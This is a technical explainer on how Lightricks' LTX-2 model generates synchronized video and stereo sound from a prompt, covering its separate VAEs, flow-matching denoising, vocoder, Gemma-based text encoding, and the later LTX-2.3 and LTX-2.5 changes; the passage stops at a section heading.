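# How LTX-2 generates synchronized audio and video in one model

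## What LTX-2 is and the ideas it builds on

LTX-2 is an AI model that turns a written prompt into a short video clip with a stereo soundtrack, which can contain speech, sound effects and background noise. The user can also add a picture for the clip to start from. Lightricks, an Israeli company best known for the photo-editing app Facetune, developed LTX-2 and published its weights in January 2026. The model has about 19 billion weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. In GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model*, the company explained that LTX-2 accepts text but does not produce language as its output.

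Suppose the prompt asks for a woman at a bus stop who says "The last bus has gone" while rain falls. Her lips have to close just as the "b" of "bus" sounds, and the rain has to sound as heavy as it looks. Earlier open video models, including Lightricks' own, produced silent clips, so a second model had to add the sound. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) argue against this split in *LTX-2*, the technical paper on the model. Lip movement depends mainly on the speech, they argue, while echo and the noises of objects depend on what is in the scene, so neither picture nor sound should be generated first on its own. They want one model of the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each combination of picture and sound given the prompt.

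A perfect silent-video model followed by a perfect sound model would produce the same range of clips as a perfect joint model, because a joint probability always splits into the probability of the video multiplied by the probability of the sound given that video. In practice, though, a video model trained without sound gets little training pressure to draw the exact mouth movements of "The last bus has gone", and the sound model then has to fit a voice to whatever the mouth does. HaCohen and colleagues report no experiment that trains both designs on the same data, so their case for joint generation rests on this reasoning and on comparisons between finished systems. They also point to earlier joint systems, including Google's Veo 3, whose design is not public, and the open model Ovi.

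In *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source*, a post on Lightricks' blog announcing the open release, Johnson claimed that the model could generate up to 20 seconds of synchronized audio and video in a single pass, with "native 4K resolution", up to 50 frames per second, expressive lip sync and detailed ambient sound. Johnson also listed text, images, video, audio and depth maps as possible inputs. News coverage such as The Decoder's *Lightricks open-sources AI video model LTX-2, challenges Sora and Veo* repeated the 20-second and 4K figures. HaCohen and colleagues also give 20 seconds, but the highest resolution they describe is 1080p, which has a quarter of the pixels of 4K.

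### From LTX-Video to LTX-2.5

The line began with LTX-Video, a silent video model with 2 billion parameters that Lightricks released in November 2024. Its selling point was speed. In *LTX-Video*, HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2024) reported that it generated five seconds of video at 768 by 512 pixels in two seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. ETCentric's *Lightricks LTX Video Model Impresses with Speed and Motion* (2024) gave the company's figure as four seconds, which is still faster than playback. A version with 13 billion parameters followed in May 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

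That larger version is probably the direct ancestor of LTX-2. In their conclusion, HaCohen and colleagues describe LTX-2 as a pretrained 13-billion-parameter video transformer with an added 3-billion-parameter audio stream. Elsewhere in the paper they give the sizes as 14 and 5 billion, and only those figures add up to the advertised 19 billion.

Lightricks (2025) announced LTX-2 on 23 October 2025 and began to open an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. Prices started at $0.04 per second of video for the fast tier and $0.16 for the top tier, which offered 4K. The announcement gave a maximum clip length of 10 seconds, which the company raised to a claimed 20 seconds at the open release. Lightricks promised the weights for later that autumn, which SiliconANGLE (2025) took to mean November. The company released them in January 2026,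 along with the paper, training tools and a distilled model, which is a version trained to finish in fewer steps.

LTX-2 is no longer the newest model in its family. LTX-2.3 came out in March 2026, and LTX-2.5 followed on 11 August 2026, according to the release entry from LTX, Lightricks' name for its video-model business. LTX-2.5 is the current version, and LTX's *API Changelog*, which runs to 2 December 2026, lists no later generation.

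LTX-2.5 differs substantially from LTX-2, so a description of LTX-2's parts may not apply to its successor. The LTX-2.5 model card from Lightricks lists a transformer with 22 billion parameters, a different text encoder and a new video decoder that, like the model itself, uses diffusion. LTX says the new model can also produce several connected shots in one generation.

Lightricks' hosted service has also dropped LTX-2. On 15 July 2026, following a schedule LTX had published in advance, the service began sending requests for LTX-2 to LTX-2.3. Since mid-August, those requests have returned an error, and LTX directs customers to LTX-2.3 or LTX-2.5. Users can still run copies of the January weights on their own machines under Lightricks' licence.

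### Latents, tokens and attention

Raw video contains far too much data for a large network to generate directly. Even a small five-second clip from the first LTX-Video, with 121 frames of 768 by 512 pixels and three colour values per pixel, contains about 143 million numbers. LTX-2 therefore works on a latent, a compressed numerical representation of the signal. It does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs an encoder that compresses the signal into a latent with a decoder that rebuilds the signal from it. The latent of the bus-stop scene contains far fewer numbers than the raw video, but the decoder can rebuild convincing rain from them. Some detail is lost, so the quality of the decoder limits the quality of the clip.

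LTX-2 has one VAE for video and another for audio, and the two latents stay separate throughout. HaCohen and colleagues chose this over a shared latent because it let them compress each signal as far as that signal allows. Separate latents also make editing easier, since a user can keep an existing video and generate only the sound for it, or keep the sound and generate only the video.

LTX-2 generates video and audio with a transformer, a network that processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In LTX-2, a video token represents a small block of the picture over a short stretch of time, and an audio token represents about 1/25 of a second of sound as 128 numbers. If the woman takes two seconds to say her sentence, it occupies about 50 audio tokens.

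Tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. From every token the network computes three lists of numbers by multiplying the token with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on. A close match gives a high score. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the average of the values under those weights. For a whole sequence at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

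$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key, and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Self-attention among the video tokens helps keep the woman's face the same from the first frame to the last. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values come from another. LTX-2 uses cross-attention to bring in the prompt, so video tokens can draw on the word "rain". It also uses cross-attention between video and audio, in both directions. The audio tokens for the "b" in "bus" can use information from the video tokens for her mouth, and those video tokens can use information from the audio.

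### Generation by denoising

LTX-2 generates all parts of a clip together, rather than from the first frame to the last, as a language model produces a sentence word by word. It starts with latents of pure random noise and removes the noise over a series of steps. This is called diffusion, and a transformer trained for it is a diffusion transformer.

Training runs in the opposite direction. The developers take a real clip, encode it into latents, mix in a random amount of noise and train the network to tell which way the noise lies. HaCohen and colleagues use a version of this method called flow matching. They name it without writing out the equation, but its usual form is short:

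$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad v = \varepsilon - x_0$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean latent, $\varepsilon$ is random noise of the same size, and $\sigma$ is the noise level, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The noisy latent $x_\sigma$ lies on a straight line between $x_0$ and $\varepsilon$, and the velocity $v$ is the direction of that line from data to noise. The network receives $x_\sigma$, the noise level and the text, and is trained to reduce the squared difference between its predicted velocity and $v$.

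To generate, the program follows the predicted velocity backwards. For example, suppose one number in a latent has a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1. At noise level 0.75, the mixture is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A step down to noise level 0.5 changes the noise level by −0.25, so the number changes by −0.25 × −3 = 0.75 and becomes 0.5, which is the equal mixture of 2 and −1.

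With a perfect velocity, one long step from −0.25 would land on 2. Generation takes many steps because there is no true clip behind the noise. Many different women, bus stops and voices are compatible with the same noisy latent, so the network's best prediction under squared error is the average of all the velocities that would fit. When the noise is heavy, following that average in one long step leads to a blur. The program therefore takes a short step, which rules out some of the possibilities, and runs the network again from the new position. Broad layout tends to settle at high noise levels and fine texture at low ones.

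LTX-2 does this to two latents at once. At every step, the transformer takes in the noisy video and audio latents and predicts a velocity for each, with cross-attention between them. The woman's mouth movements and her syllables form over the same steps, while both can still change. In a pipeline that adds sound afterwards, the picture is already final when sound generation begins.

### From prompt to clip in five steps

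HaCohen and colleagues describe the inference procedure below, which turns a prompt into a finished clip. Lightricks' *ltx-core* package, which holds the model's core code, contains the corresponding components.

1. The text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. LTX-2 uses Gemma 3, a language model from Google with 12 billion parameters, followed by small transformers that prepare one version of the text for the picture and another for the sound.

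2. The program fills a video latent and an audio latent with random noise, both sized for the length of the clip. If the user has supplied a starting picture, the video encoder compresses it, and it guides the first frame.

3. The transformer denoises both latents together. Its larger half handles the video and its smaller half the audio. At this point the picture is still small, at roughly half a megapixel, but the composition, the movement and the basic timing of speech and rain are in place.

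4. A separate network enlarges the video latent. The transformer then goes over the enlarged latent in overlapping tiles and adds fine detail, such as the texture of the woman's skin.

5. The decoders turn the latents back into signals. The video decoder produces the frames. The audio decoder produces a mel spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time, and a network called a vocoder converts that into a stereo waveform with 24,000 samples per second.

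## How video and sound are compressed into tokens and rebuilt

LTX-2's transformer works only on latents, so a clip cannot be better than what the two VAEs can rebuild. For example, if the video decoder cannot render separate raindrops from a latent, changing the prompt will not add them.

### Two VAEs instead of one

HaCohen and colleagues kept the picture and sound latents separate, although a single VAE could in principle compress both together, so that each token described the look and sound of the bus stop at one moment. They chose separate latents partly because these allow freer compression and easier editing, and let the model number picture tokens by height, width and time, and sound tokens by time alone. They also wanted to decide separately how much of the network to devote to picture and to sound.

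One second of video at 768 by 512 pixels and 24 frames a second contains about 28 million colour values, while one second of stereo sound at 16,000 samples a second contains 32,000 values. Video also repeats itself far more, since the wall of the bus shelter looks almost the same in all 24 frames. LTX-2 can therefore reduce video by a factor of nearly 200, but sound by a factor of only about 10. Sound also needs shorter time steps, because a third of a second is a reasonable unit for a picture that changes gradually but can contain several speech sounds.

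HaCohen and colleagues do not report testing a shared latent, so the size of the benefit from separate latents is unknown. A drawback of separate latents is that the transformer has to learn the connection between picture and sound, such as the closed lips and the sound of the "b" in "bus". In a shared latent, one token could contain both.

### From frames to video tokens

The video VAE divides a clip into blocks 32 pixels wide, 32 pixels high and 8 frames long, and it represents each block as one token of 128 numbers. A block holds 8,192 pixels with three colour values each, so the reduction in values is

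$$\frac{32 \times 32 \times 8 \times 3}{128} = \frac{24{,}576}{128} = 192$$

LTX-2 shares this ratio with LTX-Video, its silent predecessor. According to *LTX-Video*, other video models of that time compressed each block of 8 by 8 pixels and 4 or 8 frames into 16 numbers, a reduction of 48 or 96 to 1. Their transformers then grouped four neighbouring latent positions into one token, so each token stood for 1,024 or 2,048 pixels. This shortens the sequence but removes none of the redundancy between neighbouring positions, which repeat much of each other's content.

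The Lightricks team moved the gathering step to the start of the encoder so that later layers can remove the repetition. To check the result, they analysed the latents of 128 videos. Early in training, many of the 128 numbers in a token, which the paper calls channels, rose and fell together. By the end, the correlations between channels were close to zero, so each channel carried its own information.

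LTX-2's encoder compresses video in stages. It first folds every 4-by-4 square of pixels into one position with 48 values. The next stage halves the width and height, another halves the number of frames, and two more halve all three. Together, these steps reduce the width and height by a factor of 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 and the number of frames by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Meanwhile, the number of values at each position grows to 2,048, and a last layer cuts it to 128.

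These stages are mostly convolutions, which are small learned filters that slide over width, height and time. Because the filters overlap, a token also reflects some of what surrounds its block. Even so, few tokens are available for fine detail. If the woman's mouth is 40 pixels wide, two or three tokens side by side may have to describe eight successive positions of her lips.

The first frame is an exception to the grouping by eight. The encoder gives it a latent frame of its own, meaning one full layer of tokens for a single stretch of time, and the groups of eight begin after it. A clip of $F$ frames therefore has

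$$F' = 1 + \frac{F-1}{8}$$

latent frames. In the documentation of its core code, Lightricks gives the example of 33 frames at 512 by 512 pixels, which become 5 latent frames of 16 by 16 tokens. The formula works only if $F-1$ is a multiple of 8, which is why a five-second clip has 121 frames rather than 120.

### What "causal" means

The encoder can treat the first frame this way because it is causal, meaning that each latent depends only on the frames it covers and earlier ones. An ordinary convolution three frames long uses the current frame and one on each side, while a causal one uses the current frame and the two before it, with padding where the clip has no earlier frames. The first frame's latent therefore contains nothing from the second, so a photograph gets the same latent as the first frame of a video that opens with it.

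This property lets a user start the bus-stop clip from a picture, and it lets developers train on photographs as if they were one-frame videos. *LTX-Video* tested both kinds of VAE and found that non-causal ones were easier to train to a good reconstruction, but it used the causal kind because that made training on images and generating from a first frame simpler.

"Causal" describes only the encoder. The transformer denoises all latent frames together, and each frame can use information from later ones. The video decoder in the January release is not causal either, so it can use later latent frames when reconstructing the current one.

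### How the decoder makes up for lost detail

The decoder reconstructs 24,576 colour values from each token of 128 numbers. Compression preserves broad shapes, colours and movements well. Hair, fabric, small lettering and rain lose the most detail because they change within a few pixels, and fast movement makes the loss worse. *LTX-Video* reports that a VAE trained with the usual recipe at 192 to 1 compression could not rebuild such detail consistently, and that the flaws often became visible only when the video played. The decoder therefore has to invent some detail that looks right.

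A decoder trained only on squared error tends to produce a grey blur, which is the average of all the raindrops that would fit. The usual remedy is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real images from the decoder's output, and the decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. An ordinary discriminator receives one image at a time, so it may be unable to determine whether a soft patch comes from an out-of-focus camera or a poor decoder.

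The team's version, the Reconstruction GAN, shows the discriminator the original and the reconstruction together, and the discriminator must identify the original. This makes the discriminator's task easier and pushes the decoder to match the particular clip, whereas an ordinary GAN rewards any output that looks real. The team reported more stable training and fewer visible flaws, but illustrated the comparison with one example frame and gave no measurements.

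The decoder was also trained with a wavelet loss, which splits the original and rebuilt videos into coarse and fine components across space and time and compares them. Missing texture adds little to the total pixel error, so training on pixel error alone does little to make the decoder restore it. The wavelet loss measures errors in the fine components separately.

A further change concerned the latents themselves. For each number in a latent, a VAE's encoder predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$. Training adds a penalty that pulls them towards 0 and 1:

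$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

The penalty keeps latents in a regular range. A number incurs no penalty if its mean is always 0 and its variance is always 1, but it then carries no information. With as many as 128 channels, training tended to lower the penalty by leaving some of them with no information. The team made all channels share one variance, which spread the penalty evenly.

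The most unusual feature of LTX-Video's decoder was that it carried out the last denoising step itself. The team trained it on latents that still contained some noise:

$$\hat{p} = D(x_\sigma, \sigma), \qquad 0 \le \sigma \le 0.2$$

Here $x_\sigma$ is a latent at noise level $\sigma$, $D$ is the decoder and $\hat{p}$ is its estimate of the clean pixels. The transformer could stop slightly early, for example at noise level 0.05, and leave the decoder to remove the remaining noise. The team argued that the transformer can output only latents, which cannot hold the finest detail, while the decoder outputs pixels and learns from real ones. Training on noisy latents also prepared the decoder for the small errors that remain after a limited number of denoising steps. The decoder can take only one denoising step because it receives latents and outputs pixels.

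In an internal study, viewers strongly preferred videos that the decoder had finished denoising, starting at noise level 0.05, over videos that the transformer had denoised completely. The difference was clearest in scenes with a lot of movement. The paper does not give the percentages or the number of viewers for this comparison.

Unlike LTX-Video's decoder, the LTX-2 decoder released in January 2026 does not take a noise level as input or add random noise between its layers to vary fine texture. The transformer has to finish the denoising, and the decoder turns a given latent into the same frames every time. HaCohen and colleagues do not explain the change or list the losses they used to train LTX-2's video VAE. One possible reason for the change is that LTX-2 adds detail in a second pass at higher resolution, which the first LTX-Video did not have.

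HaCohen and colleagues also give no reconstruction scores, but an outside comparison does. For the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), developers of a competing image VAE ran still images through several systems and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{(\text{largest possible pixel value})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

A higher value means a more exact copy. The test covered general photographs from the ImageNet collection and portraits from the FFHQ collection. Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 are open video models from Alibaba.

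| VAE | Reduction in values for a still image | PSNR, ImageNet | PSNR, FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 12 to 1 | 31.3 | 38.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 16 to 1 | 31.3 | 37.8 |
| LTX-Video | 24 to 1 | 29.6 | 35.6 |
| LTX-2 | 24 to 1 | 26.1 | 33.6 |

The Wan models have an advantage because they compress less. But LTX-Video compresses exactly as much as LTX-2 and still reconstructs images more accurately. The 3.5-decibel gap on ImageNet means that LTX-2's squared error is a little more than twice LTX-Video's.

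This result does not show that LTX-2's clips look worse, because a single image tests neither motion nor the full 192 to 1 ratio, and PSNR penalises invented detail even when it is convincing. LTX-2 also did better than LTX-Video on the report's two measures of generated images, including Fréchet inception distance (38.2 against 44.9, where lower is better). Some latent spaces preserve less detail but are easier for a diffusion model to generate in. Lightricks may have accepted that trade-off, although it has not said so.

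### From sound wave to audio tokens

The audio VAE compresses mel spectrograms rather than the sound wave itself. HaCohen and colleagues took this approach from earlier sound generators such as AudioLDM and extended it to stereo.

1. The program converts the recording to stereo at 16,000 samples a second.

2. It measures each channel through a window of 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds. The window moves forward by 160 samples at a time, and this distance is the hop. Since 16,000 / 160 = 100, each channel yields 100 overlapping measurements, or spectrogram frames, per second.

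3. For each frame, the program calculates how strong the sound is at each frequency and sums the result into 64 mel bands between 0 and 8,000 hertz. The bands are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, roughly as human hearing distinguishes them. The program then takes the logarithm, so that a quiet footstep still registers next to a loud engine.

4. The encoder receives the left and right spectrograms as two layers of one picture. It halves the picture twice in both directions, which reduces 100 frames a second to 25 and 64 bands to 16. At each remaining position it stores 8 numbers, again called channels.

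5. The program joins the 8 channels and 16 bands of each time step into one list of 8 × 16 = 128 numbers. That list is an audio token.

One second of sound shrinks from 32,000 samples to 12,800 spectrogram values, and then to 25 latent tokens of 128 numbers each. That makes 3,200 numbers, a tenth of the original count. Video tokens also have 128 numbers each, but the matching size has no significance because the two VAEs learn unrelated codes.

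Each audio token contains all the frequencies and both stereo channels. If the departing bus moves from left to right, the same tokens describe its engine in both channels. This keeps the sequence shorter than if LTX-2 split the spectrogram into separate tokens for low and high sounds, as an image model splits a picture into patches. It also means that a token's position represents only a point in time.

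The audio encoder is causal too. Its first token represents one spectrogram frame (10 milliseconds), and each later token represents four (40 milliseconds). Similarly, the video VAE's first latent frame represents one video frame, and each later one represents eight.

### How the vocoder rebuilds the sound

After denoising, the audio decoder expands the tokens into two mel spectrograms, one for each stereo channel. The vocoder then turns these into sound. A spectrogram records how strong each frequency band is but not the phase, which is how far each vibration is through its cycle at a given moment. Many waveforms therefore fit the same spectrogram, and the vocoder has to produce one that sounds natural, not metallic or hollow.

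LTX-2's vocoder is a modified HiFi-GAN, a design that Kong, Kim and Bae published in 2020 for speech synthesis. Like the video decoder of LTX-Video, it learns by adversarial training. The network stretches the spectrogram in five stages, by factors of 6, 5, 2, 2 and 2, so each spectrogram frame becomes 240 samples, and 100 frames a second become 24,000 samples a second. Between the stages, filters of several widths shape the wave so the network can form both a sharp click and a slower vibration.

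HaCohen and colleagues made the vocoder produce both stereo channels together. To handle the extra work, they doubled the number of channels inside the network, from 512 to 1,024 at its widest point. Two separate mono vocoders could produce different phases for the same voice, which might make the woman's speech seem to drift from side to side, since listeners locate sounds partly by small differences in when they reach each ear.

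The vocoder also has to generate the highest frequencies. A digital recording needs at least two samples for each cycle of a vibration, so the spectrogram, which represents audio at 16,000 samples a second, contains nothing above 8,000 hertz. The output has 24,000 samples a second and can reach 12,000 hertz. The vocoder infers the band between 8,000 and 12,000 hertz from the lower frequencies.

This is often a reasonable guess. The "s" sounds in "last" and "bus" and the hiss of rain are strong just below 8,000 hertz and usually continue above it. Without the inferred band, these sounds would be less sharp. Aalto University's *Bandwidth extension (BWE)* describes sound without its upper range as dull and darker than the original.

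In a generated clip, the invented sound above 8,000 hertz only has to be plausible, because there is no original to match. But passing a user's own recording through the audio VAE and the vocoder replaces its real content above that frequency with an imitation. HaCohen and colleagues publish no test of how closely the rebuilt sound matches the original, either above or below 8,000 hertz.

The low input rate keeps the audio latents small. HaCohen and colleagues chose to run diffusion at 16,000 samples a second to save compute, then raise the rate with the vocoder, which runs once at the end.

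### One clip in numbers

Suppose the bus-stop clip has 121 frames of 768 by 512 pixels and plays at 24 frames a second, so that it lasts 5.04 seconds. For a video with $F$ frames of height $H$ and width $W$, the number of video tokens is

$$N_{\text{video}} = \left(1 + \frac{F-1}{8}\right) \times \frac{H}{32} \times \frac{W}{32} = 16 \times 16 \times 24 = 6{,}144$$

The number of audio tokens depends only on the duration. At 25 tokens a second,

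$$N_{\text{audio}} \approx 25 \times \frac{121}{24} \approx 126$$

| | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Original signal | 142.7 million colour values | about 161,000 samples at 16 kHz |
| Spectrograms | none | about 64,000 values |
| Tokens | 6,144 | about 126 |
| Numbers in the latent | 786,432 | about 16,100 |
| Overall reduction | 181.5 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |

The overall reduction for video is less than 192 to 1 because the encoder reduces the first frame only 24 to 1, since that frame's tokens cover one frame instead of eight. The ratio gets closer to 192 to 1 as the clip gets longer.

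Video makes up 98% of the tokens. *LTX-Video* describes older designs, the most compact of which uses one token for every 2,048 pixels. That design would need 24,576 video tokens for the same clip, four times as many. Using fewer tokens cuts computing time by more than a factor of four, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of tokens.

For a fixed number of frames, the frame rate changes the number of audio tokens but not the number of video tokens. If the same 121 frames play at 50 frames a second, the clip still has 6,144 video tokens, but it lasts only 2.4 seconds and needs about 60 audio tokens. The program therefore needs the frame rate to set the size of the audio latent.

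### What LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 changed

Lightricks replaced both the video VAE and the vocoder in LTX-2.3. Farbman conceded in *LTX-2.3 and LTX Desktop* that hair and edges had come out "softer than we would have liked", especially at low resolutions. The company rebuilt the VAE's architecture and trained it on better data. The new VAE has a different latent space, so its decoder cannot simply replace the one in LTX-2, where the transformer produces latents in the old space.

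The bandwidth-extending vocoder, which also arrived with LTX-2.3, consists of two networks. The first turns the mel spectrograms into a waveform at 16,000 samples a second. The second computes a new spectrogram from that waveform, at 200 frames a second, and expands each frame into 240 samples. The output has 48,000 samples a second and can carry frequencies up to 24,000 hertz, which is above the range of human hearing.

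The first waveform still contains nothing above 8,000 hertz, so the second network must infer even more than LTX-2's vocoder did. But it specialises in this task and can fill the whole audible range. Farbman reported fewer random sounds and dropouts in LTX-2.3, but Lightricks had also removed silence, noise and faulty recordings from the training data. That change may have contributed as much to the improvement as the vocoder did.

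LTX-2.5 keeps an audio output rate of 48,000 samples a second and adds a second way to decode video. The model card, Lightricks' *LTX 2.5*, lists a faster, lighter convolutional VAE and a heavier diffusion decoder that gives higher quality. Lightricks says the new decoder produces sharper faces, textures and on-screen text, but the card contains no measurements. A clip's width and height must still be multiples of 32, and its number of frames must still be one more than a multiple of 8.

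Both decoders read the same latents, according to *LTX 2.5 Diffusers*, Lightricks' guide to running the model with the Diffusers software library. A user can therefore generate a clip once and decode it with either decoder. The convolutional VAE still does all the encoding, including that of a starting picture.

The diffusion decoder starts from its own random noise and removes it, guided by the latents. With different noise, the same latent can produce slightly different raindrops, so a user who wants to repeat a result exactly has to fix the random seed for decoding too. To save memory, the decoder can split the video into overlapping tiles and denoise each one separately. The result then differs slightly from a video decoded in one piece, mainly near the tile borders.

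ComfyUI, which makes a program for running image and video models, describes a more elaborate process in LTX-2.5. It says the model generates the structure of a scene in latents compressed 8-fold in time, and also generates detailed keyframes, with more of them for complicated scenes. A diffusion stage that works on pixels then renders the video from both. In Lightricks' Diffusers guide, the decoder receives only latents, so it is unclear how much of the keyframe process is available to people who run the open weights with Diffusers.

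The diffusion decoder in LTX-2.5 returns to an idea from LTX-Video, whose decoder also removed noise while producing the pixels. LTX-Video's decoder did this in a single step, from a latent that was already almost clean. The new decoder is itself a diffusion model, and it can generate fine detail that the latents do not contain.

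## How the prompt becomes instructions for picture and speech

A clip's latents start as random noise, so unless the user adds a picture, the prompt is the model's only guide to what the clip should contain. Suppose the prompt is now a little fuller: *A woman at a bus stop says "The last bus has gone" in a tired voice with an Irish accent while rain falls.* The half of the transformer that generates the picture must produce a shelter, wet pavement and a mouth that forms five words. The half that generates the sound must produce those words as speech, in the right voice and accent, with rain in the background.

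LTX-2 converts the prompt into two sequences of numbers, called contexts, one for the video half of the model and one for the audio half. A language model, a projection matrix and two small transformers called text connectors produce the contexts. These components run once, before denoising begins, and every denoising step uses the same two contexts.

### Gemma 3 processes the prompt

Gemma 3 splits the prompt into text tokens and passes them through 48 layers. After each layer, every token is a list of 3,840 numbers. LTX-2 collects these lists, called features, and does not use Gemma to write anything at this stage. Lightricks kept Gemma's weights fixed during training. Users download Gemma separately, and its 12 billion parameters are in addition to LTX-2's 19 billion.

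HaCohen and colleagues had to work around two properties of Gemma. It is a decoder-only language model, the kind that learns to predict the next token, so its attention runs in one direction. A token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, but never on later ones. In the attention formula, the score between token $i$ and token $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} & \text{if } j \le i \\[1ex] -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

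where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$ and $k_j$ is the key of token $j$. Softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero. In the example, "tired" and "Irish" come after the quoted line, so Gemma's features for "bus" contain nothing about the accent in which the woman has to say it. Moving the accent to the front of the prompt would fix this for "bus", but then the features for "Irish" would contain nothing about the line.

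LTX-Video did not have this problem because it used T5-XXL, an older Google text encoder in which every token can draw on the whole text. Newer image and video models increasingly use decoder-only language models instead, as does LTX-2.

The other property is that training shapes Gemma's last layer for predicting the next token. Many systems take their text features only from this layer. After "The last bus has", it needs to favour words such as "gone" or "left", which is of limited use to a model that has to draw a bus stop or pronounce "has". HaCohen and colleagues therefore take features from every layer, which they describe as progressing from "raw phonetics" in the early layers to complex meaning in the later ones.

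The claim about phonetics needs some caution because Gemma receives the prompt as text. Its features can reflect only what spelling, rhyme and writing about pronunciation reveal about sound, and HaCohen and colleagues report no measurement of this. The case against relying on the last layer is stronger. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which the LTX-2 paper cites, Wang and colleagues trained 27 image generators with 12 text encoders. Generators that used last-layer features performed worse than those that used a normalized average over all layers, which followed complex prompts much better. The experiments covered only still pictures, not speech.

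### From 188,160 numbers to 3,840

According to the configuration file Lightricks published with the weights, LTX-2 takes 49 lists of 3,840 numbers for each text token, or 188,160 numbers in all. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, so the extra list is probably the token's embedding, which enters the first layer.

A component called the feature extractor reduces this to a manageable size.

1. It normalizes each layer's features. For token $t$ and layer $l$, it computes

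$$\tilde{h}_{t,l} = \frac{h_{t,l} - \mu_l}{r_l}$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the list of features, $\mu_l$ is the mean of all the features in that layer across the whole prompt, and $r_l$ is a scale for the layer. Without this step, layers with large numbers would drown out the others.

2. It joins the 49 normalized lists of each token end to end.

3. It multiplies the long list by a learned matrix $W$:

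$$c_t = W\,[\tilde{h}_{t,0};\ \tilde{h}_{t,1};\ \dots;\ \tilde{h}_{t,48}]$$

The result $c_t$ has 3,840 numbers, each a weighted sum of all 188,160 inputs. One number can depend mostly on early layers and another on late ones. $W$ has 3,840 × 188,160 weights, or about 723 million, which is more than many complete language models had a few years ago. $W$ is applied to each token separately, so the vector for "bus" still contains no information about "Irish".

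HaCohen and colleagues trained $W$ together with LTX-2 during a short first stage, using the ordinary diffusion loss, which does not directly test language understanding. If the features of "rain" did not help the transformer predict the velocity of a rainy clip, the error changed $W$ slightly. The team reports that this stage improved overall quality but gives no figure. They froze $W$ for the rest of training. Because both Gemma and $W$ were then frozen, developers can process each training caption once and store the result, which is 49 times smaller than the raw features.

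### Two connectors for two kinds of output

With the text connectors, each token's features can now include information from the tokens both before and after it. The features for "bus" can therefore reflect "tired" and "Irish", even though those words come later. Each connector is a two-layer transformer, and each layer runs 30 attention operations, called heads, in parallel on 128 numbers each.

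Both connectors receive the same output from $W$, but they have separate weights, so the video connector can learn to emphasize how a word looks on the lips and the audio connector how it sounds. A projection then adjusts each result to the width of its half of the transformer. Lightricks' documentation for its core code lists these widths as 4,096 numbers per position for video and 2,048 for audio.

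| Stage | Numbers per text token |
|---|---|
| Features from Gemma 3 | 188,160 |
| After the matrix $W$ | 3,840 |
| Inside each connector | 3,840 |
| Context for the video half | 4,096 |
| Context for the audio half | 2,048 |

Unlike Gemma and $W$, the connectors kept learning throughout the main training, together with the transformer itself.

### What the thinking tokens do

Prompts differ in length, so programs usually extend them to a fixed number of positions with meaningless padding tokens, which the network ignores. In Diffusers, the default length is 1,024. The example prompt takes up roughly 30 positions, and padding fills the rest.

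LTX-2 fills the empty positions with thinking tokens, which the code calls learnable registers. Each register is a list of numbers set during training, and it starts out the same for every prompt. Each connector has only 128 registers, so the code repeats the set to fill all the empty positions. Inside the connector, the registers take in information from the words of the prompt and from each other, so they come out with content specific to that prompt. The connector then passes the registers and the words to the transformer, which can use both.

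HaCohen and colleagues expect the thinking tokens to gather information about the prompt as a whole, such as that everything in it happens outdoors in bad weather. They also expect the tokens to supply missing details that are easier to decide at the level of meaning than in pixels or sound. The example prompt does not mention puddles or the hiss of tyres on a wet road, but a thinking token could carry something equivalent. HaCohen and colleagues have not analysed what the tokens contain after training, so neither role has been confirmed.

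The idea comes from work on images. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that large image networks were using some tokens from blank background areas to store information about the whole picture, which made those tokens poor descriptions of their own patches. Adding a few spare tokens, called registers, fixed this. Darcet and colleagues discarded the registers at the end, but LTX-2 keeps its registers as part of the output. This makes it closer to MetaQueries (Pan and colleagues, 2025), in which learned tokens collect information from a frozen language model and pass it to an image generator. However, the MetaQueries tokens go through the language model itself, while LTX-2's registers join the text only after Gemma has finished.

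LTX-2's "thinking tokens" are registers that go through the same two layers whatever the prompt asks for, and the connectors produce no words. Despite the name, this differs from a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps in words and can write more of them for a harder problem. HaCohen and colleagues list the lack of explicit reasoning among the model's limitations and leave complex narrative and factual accuracy to an outside language model that writes the prompt. If the woman has to say how long she will wait for the 9:15 bus when the clock shows 8:50, the prompt should contain the words "twenty-five minutes".

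### How the line becomes speech

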